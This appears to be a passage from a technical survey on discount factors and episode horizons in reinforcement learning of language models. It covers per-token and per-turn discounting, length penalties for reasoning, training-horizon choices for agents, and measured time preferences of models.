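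## Since 2022: discounting in the training of language models

Reinforcement learning on language models began with γ = 1 and short episodes, as in Heath's experiment. It applied no discount to rewards within a response and gave no weight to anything that happened after the response ended.

### γ = 1 and one reward at the end

A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Researchers treat writing as an MDP in which the state is the prompt plus the text so far and the action is the next token. Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) report in their survey, *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs*, that OpenAI first did this at scale in 2022 with InstructGPT. They also report that nearly all training frameworks set γ = 1 and that researchers rarely explore other values.

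Anthropic's *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) used PPO with γ = 1, as did *On the Emergence of Thinking in LLMs I* (2025), which trained models to reason at length. *Back to Basics* (2024) describes the usual reward. A separate model scores the complete response, and the final token receives this score. The other tokens receive only a small penalty if they depart from what the model would have written before this training.

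If the final reward is R and the response has T tokens, the return at token t is γ^(T−t)·R. When γ = 1, every token has a return of R. Nathan Lambert's book *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) gives this equal return as the purpose of setting γ to 1, since the algorithm then treats all the tokens as parts of one action. With γ = 0.98, the first token of a 200-token response would get 1.8% of the reward.

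A low γ shrinks the credit for early tokens, but this need not ruin training. *Post-Training Large Language Models via Reinforcement Learning from Self-Feedback* (2025) reports 88.1% accuracy on GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems, with γ = 0.98, which is only slightly higher than the 87.1% with γ = 1. If competing responses have similar lengths, a low γ doesn't change which of them gets more credit.

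Many of these recipes also include a factor λ, often 0.95, which sets how far a token's credit depends on the rewards that actually followed and how far on the critic's estimates. At λ = 0.95 per token, direct credit from the final reward halves about every 14 tokens back from the end, and the rest comes from the critic's estimates. Unlike a discount factor, λ doesn't change the credit a token gets on average if those estimates are exact.

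### The episode as a horizon

With γ = 1, every reward inside an episode has a weight of 1 and everything after the episode has a weight of 0. The length of the episode therefore sets the horizon, as γ does in a continuing task.

In Anthropic's 2022 work, the prompt could contain a long conversation, but the model learned to write only the next response, so the human's later replies had no direct effect on the reward. Training it on several responses in a row would have required another model to write the human's side.

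Suppose a user asks an ambiguous question. A guess scores 0.5, and so does the response after it. A clarifying question scores 0.2 but leads to an answer that scores 0.9. Training on single responses favours the guess. Training on pairs of responses with γ = 1 favours the clarifying question, because its total score is 1.1 and the guess's is 1.0. The clarifying question has the higher discounted total only when γ is above 0.75.

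*The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback* (2023) describes single-response training as a contextual bandit problem, in which an agent sees a situation, takes one action and receives one reward. This training has γ = 1 if each token is a time step, but is myopic, as if γ were 0, if each response is a time step. A developer's report of γ = 1 therefore gives little information about the training horizon unless it also specifies where an episode ends.

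A language model also partly sets its own horizon, because the response ends when the model generates an end token. Yang and colleagues describe several ways to limit response length. One method, ThinkPrune, gives zero reward to any response above a maximum length and lowers the maximum as training proceeds. Another, DAPO, penalises long responses by an amount that grows with the excess. Under a hard limit, a correct answer that runs one token over earns no reward, but length has no effect on reward below the limit. A discount would instead reduce the reward slightly for each extra token.

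### Tokens, turns and tasks

A language model working as an agent writes a message, such as a search query or a command, and receives a result before writing the next one. Each message is a turn. Ren, Yang and colleagues (2026) prove in *Multiscale Policy Optimization for Long-Horizon LLM Agents* that at γ = 1 a task has the same return whether one counts its steps in tokens or in turns.

When γ is below 1, it matters a great deal whether the discount applies per turn or per token. Suppose a task takes ten turns of 200 tokens each, with a reward at the end. With γ = 0.95, discounting per turn multiplies the reward by 0.63 as seen from the first turn, while discounting per token multiplies it by about 10⁻⁴⁵ as seen from the first token. A per-token discount would have to be about 0.99974 to shrink the reward as slowly as 0.95 per turn.

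This explains how a discount as low as 0.4 can be sensible. In *Kevin*, Baronio, Marsella and colleagues (2025) trained a model to write GPU kernels, the small programs that do a neural network's arithmetic on graphics chips. Over four turns, the model writes a kernel, gets feedback on whether it works and how fast it runs, and revises it. An incorrect kernel scores 0, and a correct one scores 0.3 plus its speed relative to a standard implementation. The reward for each turn is that turn's score, plus 0.4 times the next score, plus 0.16 times the one after that, and so on.

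Suppose the first kernel fails, the second works at 0.5 times the standard speed and the third at 1.5 times. Their scores are 0, 0.8 and 1.8. If the run ended there, the first turn would receive 0.32 + 0.288, or about 0.61, for leading to the other two. The researchers had first tried giving each turn only its own score, which gave no credit to weak kernels that led to strong ones. They had also tried giving every turn the best score of the run, which ignored what each turn contributed.

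At γ = 0.4 the effective horizon is only 1.7 turns, but a single turn could contain more than 16,000 tokens, all discounted equally. The researchers tested γ = 0.4 and γ = 0.8 with two ways of combining the discounted later scores, adding them up or taking the largest. Adding them up with γ = 0.4 worked best over eight turns, while taking the largest with γ = 0.8 did better when there were fewer turns. The best γ therefore depended on how the method combined the scores and how many turns the model could spend revising.

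When Kevin made 16 attempts of eight turns at each task, its best kernels ran at 1.10 times the standard speed on average. A version of the same model trained on single turns averaged 0.85 times the standard speed. Both produced a correct kernel for 82% of the tasks, so training across turns improved speed but not correctness.

Some methods use separate discount factors for tokens and turns, as *VAGEN* (2025) does. *VETTA* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2026) sets γ = 1 per token and 0.95 per turn. The turn-level calculation fixes the average credit for a message, and the token-level calculation only redistributes credit among its tokens. Combining the two levels gave higher success rates than either alone on a household task and a shopping task, though this comparison doesn't show whether 0.95 is a good choice.

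*ProCredit* (2026) tested the turn-level discount directly and found that it had the largest effect of any single design choice. The tests used group-based training, which needs no critic. The model attempts the same task several times, and each attempt gets credit according to how far its reward exceeds the group's average.

Suppose two attempts both succeed, one in five turns and the other in ten. At γ = 0.95, their first turns have returns of 0.815 and 0.630. The average is 0.722, so the first turn of the longer attempt gets negative credit. At γ = 1, both returns equal the average, so neither attempt gets any credit.

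*ProCredit* calls this effect a "length tax". Compared with agents trained using GRPO, a standard group-based method, agents trained with γ = 0.95 took 9% fewer turns with a 4-billion-parameter model and 20% fewer with a 9-billion-parameter model. The paper settles on γ = 1. It notes that another method uses 0.95 without testing alternatives and that two other papers describe any γ below 1 as incompatible with group-based training. Whether the effect is harmful depends on what the extra turns would have done, since discounting discourages both aimless wandering and a last check that would have caught a mistake.

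### Charging for reasoning tokens

*Learning to Reason Efficiently with Discounted Reinforcement Learning*, by Alex Ayoub and colleagues, uses a length tax on purpose. Reasoning models often write hundreds or thousands of tokens before they answer, which makes them slow and expensive. The reward in this method is

R = γ^K · C + F

where K is the number of reasoning tokens, C is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and F is a reward for correct formatting. The discount applies only to correctness, and tokens in the final answer don't count towards K.

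The theory treats the simpler case in which every token counts. Let p be the probability of a correct answer, L the average length of correct responses, and ε = 1−γ. For γ near 1, the discounted objective is then

J ≈ p · (1 − ε(L−1))

Each extra token reduces the reward for a correct answer by a fraction of about ε. If γ is close enough to 1, the best policy the model can represent (the Blackwell-optimal one within that set) is the most accurate and, among equally accurate policies, the one with the shortest correct answers. The length of a wrong answer doesn't affect its reward, which is always zero. The model therefore gains nothing by giving up early on a hopeless problem, though it would if every token carried a fixed penalty.

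Consider a policy that is 90% correct in 500 tokens and another that is 88% correct in 300. If every correct response has exactly the stated length, the first policy is better when

0.90 · γ⁴⁹⁹ > 0.88 · γ²⁹⁹

The longer policy has the higher discounted return only if γ²⁰⁰ is above 0.978, so γ must exceed about 0.99989. At γ = 0.9999 its return is slightly higher than the shorter policy's, 0.856 to 0.854. At γ = 0.999 it is much lower, 0.546 to 0.652, so the agent would give up two percentage points of accuracy to save 200 tokens.

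The approximation is less useful for choosing γ. Its error can be as large as ε²(H−1)(H−2)/2, where H is the maximum length. With H = 2,048 and γ at the threshold, that bound is 0.026, more than the gap in accuracy between the two policies. Ayoub and colleagues instead use binary search to look for the lowest γ that keeps training accuracy at the undiscounted level.

The table compares four models trained with and without a discount. It gives their accuracy and average response length on GSM8K; MATH, a harder set of problems; and AIME 2025, a competition for strong high-school students.

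| Test and model | Accuracy, γ = 1 | Accuracy, discounted | Tokens, γ = 1 | Tokens, discounted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, Qwen2.5 7B | 91.06% | 91.07% | 218 | 170 |
| GSM8K, Llama 3 8B | 80.87% | 81.07% | 125 | 109 |
| MATH, Qwen2.5 7B | 64.80% | 64.55% | 491 | 385 |
| MATH, Llama 3 8B | 24.48% | 24.75% | 328 | 258 |
| AIME 2025, Phi-4 | 14.00% | 19.33% | 1,264 | 800 |
| AIME 2025, Qwen2.5 14B | 10.00% | 10.67% | 891 | 700 |

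On GSM8K and MATH, accuracy hardly changed and responses became 13% to 22% shorter. Each model attempted the 30 AIME problems five times, and Phi-4's gain was only eight correct answers out of 150, from 21 to 29. On another set of olympiad problems, Phi-4's accuracy fell from 36.9% to 35.7%.

For each model and dataset, the researchers kept the discounted version with the shortest responses among those that matched the undiscounted version in training. The results therefore show that some values of γ shorten responses without a noticeable loss of accuracy, including on new problems, but not that every γ near 1 does so. When the researchers varied γ for a smaller model, Qwen3 1.7B, lower values shortened responses further but could also reduce accuracy.

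Training can also collapse if the model changes too fast, meaning that the model learns to stop early and loses the ability to reason. To guard against this, the researchers add a penalty for moving far from a recent copy of the model. When they discounted the whole response instead of only the reasoning, accuracy on GSM8K fell by 0.5 to 1 percentage points. The model sometimes left out formatting tags that the checking program required, or shortened its answers by dropping zeros from long numbers.

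The right γ also depends on how long the reasoning has to be. At γ = 0.99989, discounting over 20,000 reasoning tokens would reduce the reward for a correct answer to about 11% of its original value. A developer who tuned γ on short problems would have to raise it for models that reason at that length.

Other evidence on length is mixed. Baronio and colleagues found that a penalty on long responses made their kernel-writing model worse. *On the Emergence of Thinking in LLMs I* rewarded longer responses and reported better reasoning. Ayoub and colleagues suggest that future work let a model find solutions through long reasoning first and shorten the reasoning afterwards, which is one way to reconcile these findings.

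### How long should training tasks be?

Episode length limits how far ahead rewards count in training, so developers of agents have to choose it as carefully as earlier researchers chose γ. In *Elastic Horizon* (2026), longer fixed limits on the number of interactions improved performance on AppWorld, where tasks involve several apps, but reduced it and made training unstable on BFCL, a test of calling software functions. Jiang and colleagues found the same pattern for guidance discounts, where a longer horizon is useful only if the agent can learn from it.

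A short training horizon can leave an agent unable to finish longer tasks. In *State Representation Shapes Long-Horizon Agent Learning and Transfer* (2026), a small model that had learned by imitation to complete every four-step task completed 25% of eight-step tasks and no sixteen-step tasks. Early mistakes accounted for only part of the failure, because even when given a correct history, the model chose the right action after the fourth step only 69% of the time in eight-step tasks and 50% in sixteen-step tasks.

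A long horizon also has drawbacks. *Selecting Long-Horizon Trajectories for Reliable and Efficient Terminal-Agent Training* (2026) compared agents trained at horizons from 4K to 16K on command-line tasks. The 16K agent was the most persistent at recovering from errors, but it also kept working on problems it had already solved, and sometimes broke a working script while fixing a minor formatting issue. On one task, the 8K agent succeeded in five of eight attempts, while the 16K agent succeeded in three and its runs were nearly twice as long. Eight attempts are too few to establish that the success rates on that task differ, but the agents' records show how the extra persistence caused failures.

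Training on a longer horizon doesn't guarantee far-sighted behaviour either. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *When Greedy Wins*, trained models on 50-turn games in which the player repeatedly chooses among options with unknown average rewards. To do well, the player must sometimes explore, which means trying an option that looks worse in order to learn about it. The trained models also did well in games six times as long. On average they earned more than before training, but they were more likely to abandon the best option early and never return to it.

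Some of these models received a reward of 1 whenever they made the same choice as UCB, a standard algorithm that favours options it has tried less often. This reward is immediate, but it teaches exploration because UCB already accounts for the value of information, much as MONA's approval accounts for later outcomes. Even so, the models learned to explore less than UCB and often scored higher on average.

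### Do language models prefer earlier rewards?

Economists infer people's discount rates from choices between a smaller payment soon and a larger one later. *Utility Engineering* (2025) applied this method to language models, which chose between $1,000 now and an amount between $500 and $30,000 after 1 to 60 months. For each delay, the researchers estimated the later amount that a model valued as much as $1,000 now. A hyperbolic curve fitted GPT-4o's choices closely, while the exponential curve that a constant γ produces fitted them poorly. The hyperbolic fit tended to improve with model size.

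*Utility Engineering* concludes that larger models place considerable weight on the future. The shape of the discount curve alone doesn't support this, because the weight also depends on the rate. A hyperbolic agent with k = 1 per month gives a reward 60 months away a weight of 1.6%, while an exponential agent that discounts by 1% a month gives it 55%.

In *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model*, Rios-Sialer, Darveshi and colleagues (2026) measured the discount rate, k, of language models with a questionnaire designed for people. The models' rates were below 0.005 per day, compared with about 0.013 for people. At these rates, a payment 100 days away keeps at least 67% of its value for the models and about 43% for people.

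These numbers may not reflect a stable preference. The same researchers offered models $20,000 in six months or a much larger sum in ten years, and sometimes added a deadline of one to five years, which only the first option could meet. Their main model, Qwen3-4B, still chose the second option about half the time, depending largely on the order of the options. Of 30 models tested, only leading commercial ones chose correctly at least 95% of the time.

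*Sparks of Rationality* (2026) found no consistent discounting in most of the models it tested, including several that reason before answering. *Utility Engineering* excluded models with inconsistent choices from its main analysis, so its curves describe only the more consistent ones. *Temporal Preferences in Language Models for Long-Horizon Assistance* (Mazyaki, Naghizadeh and colleagues, 2025) found that reasoning models such as DeepSeek-Reasoner chose later payments when the prompt encouraged them to think about the future.

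A model's choice about money may not reveal its own preference. *EconEvals* (2025) asks a model to choose for a user between $100 now and a larger sum later, and calculates the annual interest rate that best fits its answers. A model that recommends waiting only when the later sum is more than $100 would grow to in a bank is giving ordinary financial advice. Its answers, like those of Ramsey's lender, reflect the interest rate rather than impatience.

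The discount used in training is an unlikely source of these preferences. It applies per token or turn, whereas the questions are about months. "Take $1,000 now" and "wait five years" are both short answers that end the episode at about the same point, so no value of γ gives a reason to prefer either. If a model did carry γ = 1 over from tokens to months, it would show no discounting.

Human text is a more plausible source, since it contains many examples of people who discount hyperbolically. Larger models imitate text better, which would explain why the hyperbolic fit improves with size. Human text also contains much advice to save and be patient, and the people who rate a model's responses may prefer prudent ones. Either could make models more patient than people. This is still a guess, because larger models also differ from smaller ones in their later training.

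The same difficulty arises in judging from a model's writing whether it plans ahead. Suppose a polite assistant can begin a reply in two equally neutral ways, one of which usually leads to an insult. A model trained only to predict the next word of polite text would avoid that opening because polite writers seldom use it. A model trained with γ = 1 and a penalty at the end of the reply would also avoid it, because the penalty counts in full against the first word. Both would look far-sighted, although only the second was trained on a reward that depended on what came later.

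Researchers could separate the two explanations by training copies of one model with different discount factors and episode lengths, then asking each copy the same questions about money and time. None of these studies of time preference did this. Rios-Sialer and colleagues showed that a developer can change the preference without retraining the model. They added a fixed pattern to Qwen3-4B's internal activity, which multiplied the odds of it choosing a long-term completion over a short-term one by about 3.4. Stronger versions of the pattern made the model's writing worse.
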